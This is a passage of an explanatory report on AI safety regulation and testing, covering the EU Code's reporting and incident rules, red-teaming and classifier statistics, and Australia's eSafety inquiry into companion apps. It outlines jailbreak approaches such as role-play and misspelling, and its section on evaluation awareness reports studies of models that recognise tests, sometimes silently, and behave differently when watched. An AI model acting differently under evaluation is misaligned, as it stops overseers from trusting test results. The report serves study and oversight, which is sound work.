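The signatories could work on one in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's meeting in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how models behave in service could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This also matters for the forecasts, since developers must use their best efforts to collect information for them after release. If Alder's customers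 connect the model to tools that its testers never tried, for example, the model may be closer to the next tier than the tests suggested.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

Before releasing the model, Alder writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, Alder explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made the decision, and what would invalidate its reasoning. An example might be a new technique that gets past its identity checks.

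The report also contains the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check, for example, whether the model failed a hacking challenge because it lacked the ability or because the testing software crashed. Five samples won't reveal a rare problem, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Alder must normally give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model is on the market. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes Alder is acting in good faith and has an interim report. Alder must then update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If Alder deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the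 new assessment before releasing the change.

Alder also has to assign responsibility for each part of this work. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees risk management
- the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates
- at least one other executive, who doesn't run research or products, supports and monitors that work
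- someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board

An executive whose job is to launch the model therefore can't be the only one checking whether it is safe to launch. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power, though smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement. At least once a year after release, Alder must assess whether its framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. Few other rules for frameworks require a company to report where it adopted a measure but didn't apply it.

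If something goes badly wrong, Alder has to send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm, and runs from when Alder learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
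| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Alder must file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These duties could cover some of the harms that Alder left out of its list of systemic risks. If Harbour's Model 1 ran on Alder's new model and contributed to a user's suicide, Alder might have to report the death within ten days of finding out. But Harbour would probably know first, so the Code requires Alder to tell the companies that use its model how to report incidents, though it doesn't require Harbour to report them.

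### How much the chapter leaves to the developer

Soder and Prović describe the Code as more prescriptive than earlier international frameworks, including the Seoul commitments. This is true of its procedures and deadlines, but the Code lets developers make many of the decisions that determine how safe a model must be.

| Subject | What the text fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must assess | Which other risks are systemic, and how detailed the scenarios should be |
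| Tiers | They must be measurable and include one the model has not reached | Where each tier starts, and how large the safety margin is |
| Evaluations | Rigorous tests, normally with outside evaluators | Which tests to run |
| Safety measures | They must hold up against deliberate attacks | Which measures to use, and how often they may fail |
| Security | A minimum type of attacker to defend against, and a list of measures | Alternatives that achieve the same objectives |
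| Public information | Summaries of frameworks and reports, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | What to remove for safety, security or commercial reasons |

The requirements in the security row are precise. The attackers a developer must plan for include a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The listed measures include multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months on who can access unreleased weights. A developer can replace a listed measure but must explain how the alternative achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from all of this protection if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

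Elsewhere, the standard is often "appropriate" or "state of the art". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks, so the companies help set the standard that the AI Office will apply to them. A developer could raise that standard for everyone by publishing a better test, but if all the leading developers have weak tests, the AI Office will find it harder to show that one of them has fallen short.

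The main argument for this discretion is that methods change quickly. Soder and Prović write that regulators face a dilemma because specific rules can become obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The August 2025 version of METR's example had one tier for cyberattacks, and METR added the 40-hour tier by November. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If the drafters had written an eight-hour tier into the text, developers might have been working with an outdated number long before the first review.

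A fixed list of tests could also discourage developers from finding better ones. A company might run the required benchmark and stop there, even if a newer method would reveal a serious danger. The Code instead requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and recognises alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. Microsoft made a similar case for flexibility in its framework, which uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of frontier risks is still developing.

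The case against discretion is that outsiders can't easily check how a company has used it. A reader of Alder's public summary may learn that the company assessed the cyber risk and found it acceptable, but not that its red-teamers still succeeded once in 300 attempts. The AI Office would see much more, but it would have to judge a tier, a safety margin and an acceptable failure rate that Alder had chosen itself, and another developer's report might use different ones.

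AIGI (2025), the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, reported on a meeting about better risk tiers. One conclusion was that developers should estimate risk in numbers where they can, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and use systematic qualitative methods where they can't. A capability tier shows that a model can do something harmful. An estimate of the resulting harm would also help the public understand how much risk the model poses and how much a particular safeguard reduces it. Harm from AI is hard to estimate because there are few past disasters to calculate a rate from, and a precise-looking number could be a guess. But if developers publish their assumptions, as Harbour did with its written error limit, outsiders can at least challenge them.

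The speed of technical change is a good reason to let developers choose their tests and safeguards, but a much weaker one to let them choose how much risk everyone else should bear. In its 2023 list, the UK government suggested that companies consult governments and other outsiders on their thresholds, because the consequences fall on society. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. The EU's Code, published 14 months later, still left each developer to set its own. A regulator could instead set the acceptable level of risk and leave the methods to developers. Alder would still choose how to test its model and which filters to install, but it would no longer decide for itself whether one successful attack in 300 was good enough.

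## How do the listed testing techniques work, and what can they show?

Alder's red-teamers succeeded once in 300 attempts, and Harbour's Models 1 to 3 never encouraged self-harm in 200 test conversations. The testers wrote the inputs themselves, and real users will write different ones, so failure rates in real use may differ from 0.3% and zero. How much a test can show about later use depends largely on how the testers chose their inputs.

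### Red-teaming, from plan to retest

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) divides red-teaming into four steps: planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, interviewed experts and companies for the paper and took part in red-teaming exercises. It offers the steps as emerging good practice, not as formal guidance.

The team first chooses a harm and defines it, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. It should also decide in advance what result would show that the model is unsafe. Then it invents users, such as a child who stumbles on harmful material while asking about something else, or an adult who wants that material and keeps trying to get round the filters.

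Testers attack the model by typing prompts, reading the replies and pursuing whatever seems to work. Common approaches include role-play, deliberate misspelling and instructions that discourage the model from refusing. Models that withstand each approach alone often fail against a combination. Testers can also have a language model write thousands of variations on their prompts.

The team records each attempt and calculates an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harm. Some testers grade replies in more detail. ActiveFence, a safety company, separates refusals from replies in which the model didn't understand the request, because a more capable version might understand it and comply.

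The company then has to fix what the team found, perhaps by adding filters, retraining the model or cancelling the release. Experts told Ofcom that companies find this difficult, and that some skip it in their hurry to launch.

Ofcom recommends a new exercise after every major change, though it doesn't make retesting a separate step. A good retest includes the old attacks, new ones, and some harmless prompts to check that the model still answers them. Harbour reran only its original 200 conversations after adding its crisis classifier. If its engineers had used those conversations to tune the classifier, a good result would show little about how it handles users who phrase things differently.

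Ofcom estimated the cost of an exercise using a fictional case. A large social media service, popular with children, wants to add a chatbot and tests whether it produces eating disorder content. The service needs 12 people and 143 person-days:

- 10 days to assemble the team
- 12 to set objectives
- 21 to develop scenarios
- 55 to run about 10,000 prompts
- 30 to analyse the results
- 15 to write the report

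The estimate assumes this is the service's first exercise and excludes the cost of computing and of any fixes. The same work would occupy all nine of Harbour's employees for more than three weeks and cover one kind of harm. A smaller exercise can still be useful, and Ofcom says one person could test for a handful of harms.

No company had published the full costs of its testing exercises when Ofcom wrote the paper, and Ofcom asked readers whether its own estimate was realistic. OpenAI reportedly paid 50 experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, which implies total fees of $50,000 to $200,000. Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers.

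Red-teaming also misses things. One interviewee told Ofcom that reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of looking at content. Audio and video take longer to check than text, so reviewers are more likely to overlook something in them. A determined attacker may spend hours on one conversation, which a team with thousands of prompts to run can't easily imitate. The law also limits what testers may try to generate for some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery.

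The results apply only to the version that the team attacked, so a company with several models has to test each one. eSafety found that the providers of two of the four companion apps had not done this.

### One name for several activities

Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, point out that developers use "red-teaming" for quite different exercises. These are the main types they describe:

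| Activity | Example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing by a company's own experts | Microsoft had 20 specialists explore GPT-4 and Bing, then more than 50 join weekly sprints | Finding problems early, with full knowledge of the system |
| Stress testing by outside experts | OpenAI's 50 experts tested GPT-4 before release | Finding problems that need specialist knowledge |
| Public contest | About 2,200 people had 50 minutes each at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 | Finding a wide range of flaws quickly |
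| Adversary simulation | RAND had 14 teams of three plan a hypothetical biological attack | Finding out whether a model would help a real attacker |

Only RAND's exercise had a control group. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet, and eight experts judged the plans. The comparison matters because a model can produce alarming text that is no more useful than a web search. But with 14 teams split among three conditions (two models and internet only), the exercise could have detected only a large difference. Simulations are also expensive, so Ee and colleagues suggest reserving them for catastrophic threats.

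Even experts define red-teaming in conflicting ways. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that attacking a model with prompts is closer to software stress testing than to red-teaming in cybersecurity, where a team may spend weeks trying to break into an organisation. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA describes red-teaming as a manual activity, whereas Ofcom accepts automated attacks. eSafety's definition gives "penetration testing" as another name for red-teaming.

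When a company reports that it red-teamed its model, it may mean that one engineer spent an afternoon typing offensive prompts, or that specialists spent a month pursuing a realistic attack goal. To tell the difference, a regulator has to ask who attacked which version of the model, for how long, with what access and with what goal.

### Violet-teaming

Violet-teaming examines the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, Titus and Russell (2023) explain that a red team looks for weaknesses, a blue team builds defences, and purple-teaming combines the two. Violet-teaming also covers how a system can benefit society and how people might use or misuse it in practice.

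Violet teaming remained mostly an idea for some time. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier attempt to carry it out when they reported on a pilot workshop in *Violet Teaming in Practice*. In three sessions of about an hour each, groups of four or five experts discussed a hypothetical AI system for detecting disease outbreaks. First, as advisers, they proposed a useful capability. Then, as attackers, they looked for ways to exploit it. Finally, as government managers, they worked out how to introduce it while dealing with the problems they had found.

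The groups concluded that the proposed capabilities would give little help in designing a dangerous pathogen, contrary to what the usual warnings about AI and biology would suggest. They worried more that an attacker could flood the system with false alarms to hide a real outbreak. One group suggested that staff phone the laboratory to confirm any serious result, a safeguard that testers would be unlikely to think of if they examined only the model.

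Harbour could do the same before letting its characters message users first. The founder might start with the benefit to isolated users, then consider how the messages could make someone more dependent, and then ask a crisis counsellor to help set limits.

None of this measures how a model behaves. The workshop was about a system that did not exist, and the organisers assessed their own pilot without comparing it with another method. Violet-teaming can help a company decide what to build and what to test, but it can't show that a finished model is safe.

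### What a clean result can establish

To estimate how often a model fails, a company needs prompts that resemble real use. Suppose Harbour picks 300 of its users' opening messages at random, runs them through Model 1 and finds no harmful replies. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because 300 prompts may miss a rare problem.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower. Harbour can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

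Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* independent, representative trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the bound is 0.1%. Harbour would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to lower it to one in 10,000. For a service that sends a million replies, an upper bound of 1% still allows for as many as 10,000 failures.

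The rule doesn't work for hand-picked attacks, because they aren't a random sample. Red-teamers look for difficult cases, so their success rate may be far higher than the failure rate for ordinary users. Even if all their attacks fail, someone could later discover a technique that works nine times out of ten.

The attempts may not be independent either. If a language model turns 30 basic ideas into 10,000 prompts, many of them will probably succeed or fail together. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for 10,000 clean attempts, but the evidence may be closer to that from 30 independent attempts, for which the bound is 10%.

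Alder's single success in 300 attempts therefore mainly shows that its protections can fail. Even if the attempts had been a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.6%, compared with the observed 0.3%. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent one-in-300 chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

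### Automated evaluations and China's pass marks

In an automated evaluation, software sends a fixed list of prompts to the model, people or another program grade the replies, and the company gets a percentage score. Ofcom describes an early version of a benchmark from ML Commons, an industry and research group. This version had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and an AI model labelled the replies.

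When every model gets the same list of prompts, a company can compare its models and cheaply repeat the test after each update. But the list goes out of date as users' language changes, and a developer may, deliberately or not, train a model on prompts that have become public. A list of single questions also can't show what happens after weeks of conversation. If a program scores the answers, its errors affect the result.

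A fixed test also lets a regulator set a pass mark. China has done this in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 types of risk, from political offences such as inciting subversion to pornography, discrimination and danger to someone's physical or mental health. It therefore serves political control as well as user safety. These are its main tests of a model's output:

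| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether replies are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of them |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

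The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text. The other numbers come from an appendix of test methods marked "for reference", which also calls for monthly updates to the question banks. Testing both kinds of refusal is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

The 90% pass mark is lenient for serious harms. Model 5, which encouraged self-harm in 7% of Harbour's test conversations, would pass if Harbour's 200 scripts were typical of the sample. Averaging across all 31 risks can also hide failure on one of them. The appendix sets a minimum of 50 questions on each of 17 risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, including danger to physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000, 20 questions on one risk make up 1%, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them, and a model could fail all 10 and still score 99%.

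Chance also affects results near the pass mark. A model required to refuse at least 95% of 300 sampled questions can answer no more than 15. If its true refusal rate is 94%, it will still pass about a quarter of the time. A company could exploit this by retesting the model until it passes, unless the company has to report every attempt.

The numbers still give an inspector something definite to check, which the general frameworks don't. Comparing companies is harder, because each provider can build its own question bank and easier questions produce a better score. According to a note with the English translation, the stricter measures may also be hard to enforce because companies in China compete intensely and release new models quickly.

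### Classifiers and false alarms

Companies use classifiers to score tests and, on a live service, to screen both users' messages and the model's replies. The replies need their own check because an innocent question can produce a harmful answer.

To measure a classifier's errors, testers collect messages, have people label them, and compare the labels with the classifier's decisions. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.

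Suppose Harbour's users send a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the million messages, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of these but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Most flags are wrong because harmless messages are so much more common, not because the classifier is unusually bad. If 10,000 of the messages were harmful, nearly half the flags would be correct.

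Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how Harbour responds to a flag. Showing helpline details to 10,000 people who don't need them would do little harm, although it may annoy some of them. Banning 10,000 innocent users would be unacceptable. Having a person check every flag for a minute would take about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

A single error rate would not show any of this. eSafety's notices define the error rate as the percentage of all predictions that are wrong, which is about 1% here. A useless classifier that never flagged anything would make only 100 mistakes in a million predictions, an error rate of 0.01%. Regulators therefore need both recall and the false-positive rate for each kind of harm.

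Many classifiers also produce a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. Harbour could flag only messages classified as harmful with a high confidence score, which would reduce false alarms but miss more people in crisis.

Recall is hard to measure when harm is rare. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one harmful message, so testers usually have to assemble a set with many more. The classifier may then do well on familiar examples but miss new slang. Checking 300 random messages that it didn't flag wouldn't help much. Even if all 300 were harmless, by the rule of three, up to 1% of the 990,000 or so unflagged messages could still be harmful, which is nearly 10,000.

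Real classifiers can be much worse than Harbour's. In Ofcom's own study, one popular tool failed to recognise 87% of the hate speech in a test set. A developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. Ofcom also warns that classifiers can confuse supportive advice about suicide with content that promotes it. A companion app that made this mistake could block a reply that a person in crisis needs.

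### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group, monitors the results, and widens access if they are good enough. Harbour could decide in advance what would make it withdraw a new model, then offer the model to 1% of its adult users for two weeks and read a random sample of conversations every day. This covers much that scripted tests leave out, such as real users, long conversations and the filters working together.

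A small first stage can easily miss a rare failure. If a model causes serious harm once in 10,000 conversations and the first stage has 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that the stage will include no such case. Harbour also has to notice any harm that occurs. User reports help, but someone who has become attached to a character may not report the harm, and dependence may take longer than two weeks to develop.

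Companies also limit releases to keep risky abilities away from most people. Ofcom reports that OpenAI restricted Voice Engine, which creates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests revealed a high risk of misuse. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that block high-risk subjects, and a few vetted partners got Mythos 5 without those blocks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a similar arrangement for the next version.

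Vetted partners may find faults and suggest improvements, but their behaviour is little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access. The approach also works only if the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

### Third-party audit

A third-party audit can cover the model itself as well as the company's management system. The auditors agree on the scope, obtain access, run their own tests or check the company's, compare the results with the company's claims and report what they found.

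Ee and colleagues argue that outside testers need access, independence, expertise and resources. Ordinary customer access may be too limited, because testers may need to fine-tune the model or compare related versions. To keep the testing independent, the company shouldn't be able to choose a convenient method or suppress a bad result. Testing for some risks requires rare expertise. Testers also need enough time, money and computing power to do more than try a few prompts.

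Testers often lack some of these. Ofcom found that some developers prohibited outside testing, and that researchers who did it anyway risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Most independent exercises by journalists and civil society groups used few prompts or covered a narrow range of harms.

An auditor who only repeats a company's test can catch invented results but not flaws in the test's design. If an auditor reran Harbour's 200 conversations, Models 1 to 3 might again produce no bad replies, even if all 200 scripts were too direct to resemble a real crisis. The auditor should therefore add conversations that Harbour has never seen.

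Outside tests can also support a developer's conclusion on one question while others remain uncertain. Anthropic reported that tests by METR supported its conclusion about how much Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were speeding up its own AI research. But in the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

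### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. Researchers have growing reason to doubt this. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

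*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Twelve models read them and answered questions about where each one came from. The researchers calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model did best within each commercial family. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among the most capable models.

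These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The real records came from public sources and may not match any one company's traffic. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They identify patterns in the model's internal activity that go with this recognition, strengthen or weaken them, and see what changes. When Anthropic weakened some of these patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, according to a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended partly on recognising them.

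Other studies look at what models write in their reasoning before they reply. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention being tested and that this inflates their measured safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals.

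The effect can also go the other way, because a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety. A company therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from its safety score.

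Some evidence is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found such remarks extremely rare. But its researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning, and thought some models probably recognised a test without mentioning it.

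That possibility makes the remarks an unreliable warning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in normal use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, but a gap of 7 percentage points between tests and normal use remained. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. The experiment shows that a model can stop mentioning the test and still behave differently, but not how common this is, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to do it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 often recognised evaluations and did not always say so.

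Developers have sometimes discounted their own test results. In one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, scenarios tempted the model to commit blackmail and other crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model repeatedly mentioned being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test result with a measure of how easily the model can recognise the test. Companies can also build tests from real conversations and compare the results with random checks of the live service. That comparison is fairly practical for Harbour, because conversations about self-harm occur often enough to study. Alder can't wait for a real cyberattack to find out whether its tests were accurate, so it has to rely more on tests that its model may recognise.

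## What did Australia's regulator find when it asked four companies?

In October 2025, eSafety questioned four companies that run companion apps. Two of them, Chub AI and Nomi, hadn't red-teamed all their models, and neither employed anyone whose main job was safety.

### Who had to answer, and why

eSafety sent the notices under section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021, which lets it demand a one-off report on how a service met the Basic Online Safety Expectations during a set period. eSafety allows at least 28 days for a reply. The company must fill in eSafety's template and answer every question truthfully. It must supply information even if a contract makes it confidential, though it can say what it thinks eSafety shouldn't publish. When eSafety announced the four notices, it put the maximum penalty for failing to comply at A$825,000 a day, slightly more than the figure in its general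 guidance.

Generative AI was eSafety's theme for new notices in 2025–26, but OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot, didn't receive one. An eSafety spokesperson said this was because the inquiry focused on companion tools and no industry code would cover ChatGPT until March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Australia Tells AI Chatbot Companies to Detail Child Protection Steps* (2025). eSafety also had a practical reason to keep the list short. It usually limits a round of one-off notices to about four companies because a larger number would delay the review and the report, staff explained in an April 2026 briefing released in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026).

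The inquiry was mainly about children. Schools had told eSafety that pupils as young as 13 spent up to five hours a day talking to chatbots, sometimes sexually. In 2026, after sending the notices, eSafety surveyed a demographically representative sample of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 8% had ever used an AI companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI was the most popular, used by 5%, followed by Chai with 1%, Chub AI with 0.4% and Nomi with 0.3%. The survey can't reliably rank the smaller apps, because 0.3% of the sample is only about six children.

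### Which frameworks and tests they used

None of the four companies named a framework for July to September 2025. They could add frameworks that weren't on eSafety's list, so the result doesn't depend on which ones eSafety chose. eSafety called its list a sample and described AI safety governance as "an evolving field".

eSafety's definition of a framework was broad enough to include a company's own written system of rules and controls. A company with a good internal system could have reported it, although some may have assumed that the question was only about published frameworks.

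Character.AI came closest to claiming that it used one. It told eSafety that it didn't explicitly address every aspect of the listed frameworks, but that its operations did "align with the underlying principles". This may be true, since Character.AI reported regular testing, a separate service for under-18s with stricter filters, and advice from outside child safety organisations, all of which a framework such as Safety by Design would encourage. But most frameworks have similar principles, and nearly any company with a safety team could claim to follow them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can check a company's statement of applicability to see which measures it left out and why. A regulator would need the same information to check Character.AI's claim, but eSafety didn't publish a comparison of the company's measures with those in any framework.

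All four companies reported red-teaming, which eSafety had recommended since 2023, along with violet-teaming and third-party audits, in a release carried by Medianet. They differed in how much they tested and what they did next:

| Company | Models it red-teamed | What it changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models in service, regularly | Retrained classifiers and identified new ones, updated safety policies, adjusted models |
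| Chai | Each model before release, then all models in service, regularly | Retrained classifiers, improved its screening of prompts, began introducing a system to refuse or redirect messages about self-harm and child abuse |
| Nomi | Some models | Adjusted system prompts, held back models that failed self-harm checks |
| Chub AI | Some models | Nothing during the quarter |

Nomi was the only one of the four companies that reported holding back a model because of a test. It also said it had tested its proprietary model for self-harm and child abuse material with thousands of beta testers. Nomi had only seven employees and didn't apply its tests to every model, but it had at least one rule that could stop a release, which is an important part of any framework.

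Chub AI's answer could mean that its testers found nothing, or that they found problems the company ignored. eSafety doesn't explain which. It also published no attack success rates, hours of testing or numbers of testers for any of the four companies, so readers can't tell how thoroughly Character.AI and Chai tested, even though both said they covered every model.

eSafety considers it best practice to red-team every model, but acknowledged that some providers may lack the skills, money or staff to do so.

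### What they checked while people were chatting

eSafety also asked whether the companies checked users' prompts and the models' outputs for three kinds of material: self-harm, pornography (including sexual chats with children), and "new" child sexual exploitation and abuse material, meaning material that isn't yet in the databases companies use to recognise known images. These are the shares of each company's models that had no check:

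| Check | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, new child abuse material | None | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Prompts, self-harm | None | 22% | 50% | 100% |
| Prompts, pornography | None | 22% | 50% | 100% |
| Outputs, new child abuse material | None | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Outputs, self-harm | None | 11% | 17% or 83% | 89% |
| Outputs, pornography | None | 11% | 33% or 67% | 89% |

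The shares leave out models eSafety wouldn't expect a company to check, such as those that only analyse content for safety. Chub AI's 89% therefore means it checked the outputs of none of its relevant models. It relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, and had no way of finding out whether they were. Its only safeguard for prompts was a list of banned words and phrases related to child abuse, which a user might get round by misspelling a word.

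Only a third of Chai's models produced text, images or video, and the outputs of one in three of those went unchecked, which is 11% of all its models. An outside partner hosted this proprietary model for Chai and checked only the prompts. The 22% of Chai's models with unchecked prompts may be audio models, because eSafety's main criticisms covered only text, image and video models and didn't include Chai's prompt checks.

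eSafety's figures for Nomi's output checks contradict each other. In its main discussion, eSafety reports that Nomi did not check for self-harm on 17% of its models or for pornography on 33%. In its description of the accompanying chart, it gives 17% and 33% as the shares that Nomi *did* check, which leaves 83% and 67% unchecked. Nomi's percentages are all roughly multiples of one sixth, so it probably ran six models. Either one of them or five of them could have encouraged self-harm without an output check to catch it. Someone may have confused the checked and unchecked shares in one of the two places, but eSafety's other findings don't show which version is correct. For child abuse material the share is 50% either way.

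Chai, Character.AI and Nomi fine-tuned models on individual and collective chat histories, so a harmful conversation could influence how a model talks to other people. Chai and Character.AI said they checked this data for all three kinds of harmful material. Nomi said it used a classifier for child abuse and self-harm. Chub AI didn't train on users' chats, but it fine-tuned more than half its models on other data and never checked that data for self-harm or pornography.

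None of the four used sentiment analysis, software that estimates whether the tone of a text is positive, negative or neutral. eSafety sees it as a way to detect when a conversation is drifting towards harm. Chai objected that it doesn't suit fiction, where a character can be miserable while the user enjoys the story, and said the company instead classified what users were trying to do. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model detects distress by itself. Chai's objection is reasonable, and Nomi's may be too, but a company needs to measure how often its alternative misses someone in trouble, and Nomi reported no such measurement.

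### What happened after a check caught something

Character.AI directed users to help when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm, though such a list can miss indirect messages. On its service for under-18s, a classifier also checked the model's replies for signs of either. The other three companies did less. Chub AI didn't check prompts for self-harm, and Nomi didn't direct users to help when it detected self-harm.

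eSafety also criticised Chai for not directing users to help. Yet Chai told eSafety that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched to a model that provided "resources and de-escalation". Both accounts could be accurate if those resources didn't include a crisis service, but eSafety doesn't explain the difference.

Chub AI, the company with the fewest checks, had one of the firmest responses to child abuse material. When it detected such images in prompts, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account. However, this response covered only what its limited tools could find. Chai and Nomi gave no such warning for new material and didn't report any to the authorities or to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children. When people repeatedly asked for abuse material, Nomi suspended them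 for only seven days, which eSafety considered inappropriate. Character.AI reported known material in prompts to NCMEC, but not new material.

### Staff, user reports and error rates

Character.AI had 37 people working on safety: 16 moderators, five engineers who spent at least half their time on it, and 16 others. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. Nomi said its seven employees shared the work, so they had to fit it around their other duties. eSafety thought even Character.AI's team was small for its number of users, who reportedly included nearly 160,000 a month in Australia alone.

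User reports are a poor guide to which of these apps was safest. Worldwide, Character.AI confirmed more than 5,300 reports about pornography, child abuse material and self-harm during the quarter. Chai confirmed 540, Chub AI 47 and Nomi four. Character.AI's total partly reflects its size. eSafety also counted only reports that a company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms, which makes a service with few rules look safer. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or prohibit the promotion of self-harm, so it had no breaches of either kind to confirm. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content.

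eSafety asked for the error rate and confidence score of each safety tool. Their replies showed how little some of the companies knew about their own filters:

- Chub AI had neither figure for any tool.
- Nomi had once had them for some tools, more than a year earlier, but no longer recorded them. For other tools it didn't know.
- Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, and gave no confidence scores.
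- Character.AI said its methods didn't produce either figure. It measured recall and precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and estimated how common harmful content was.

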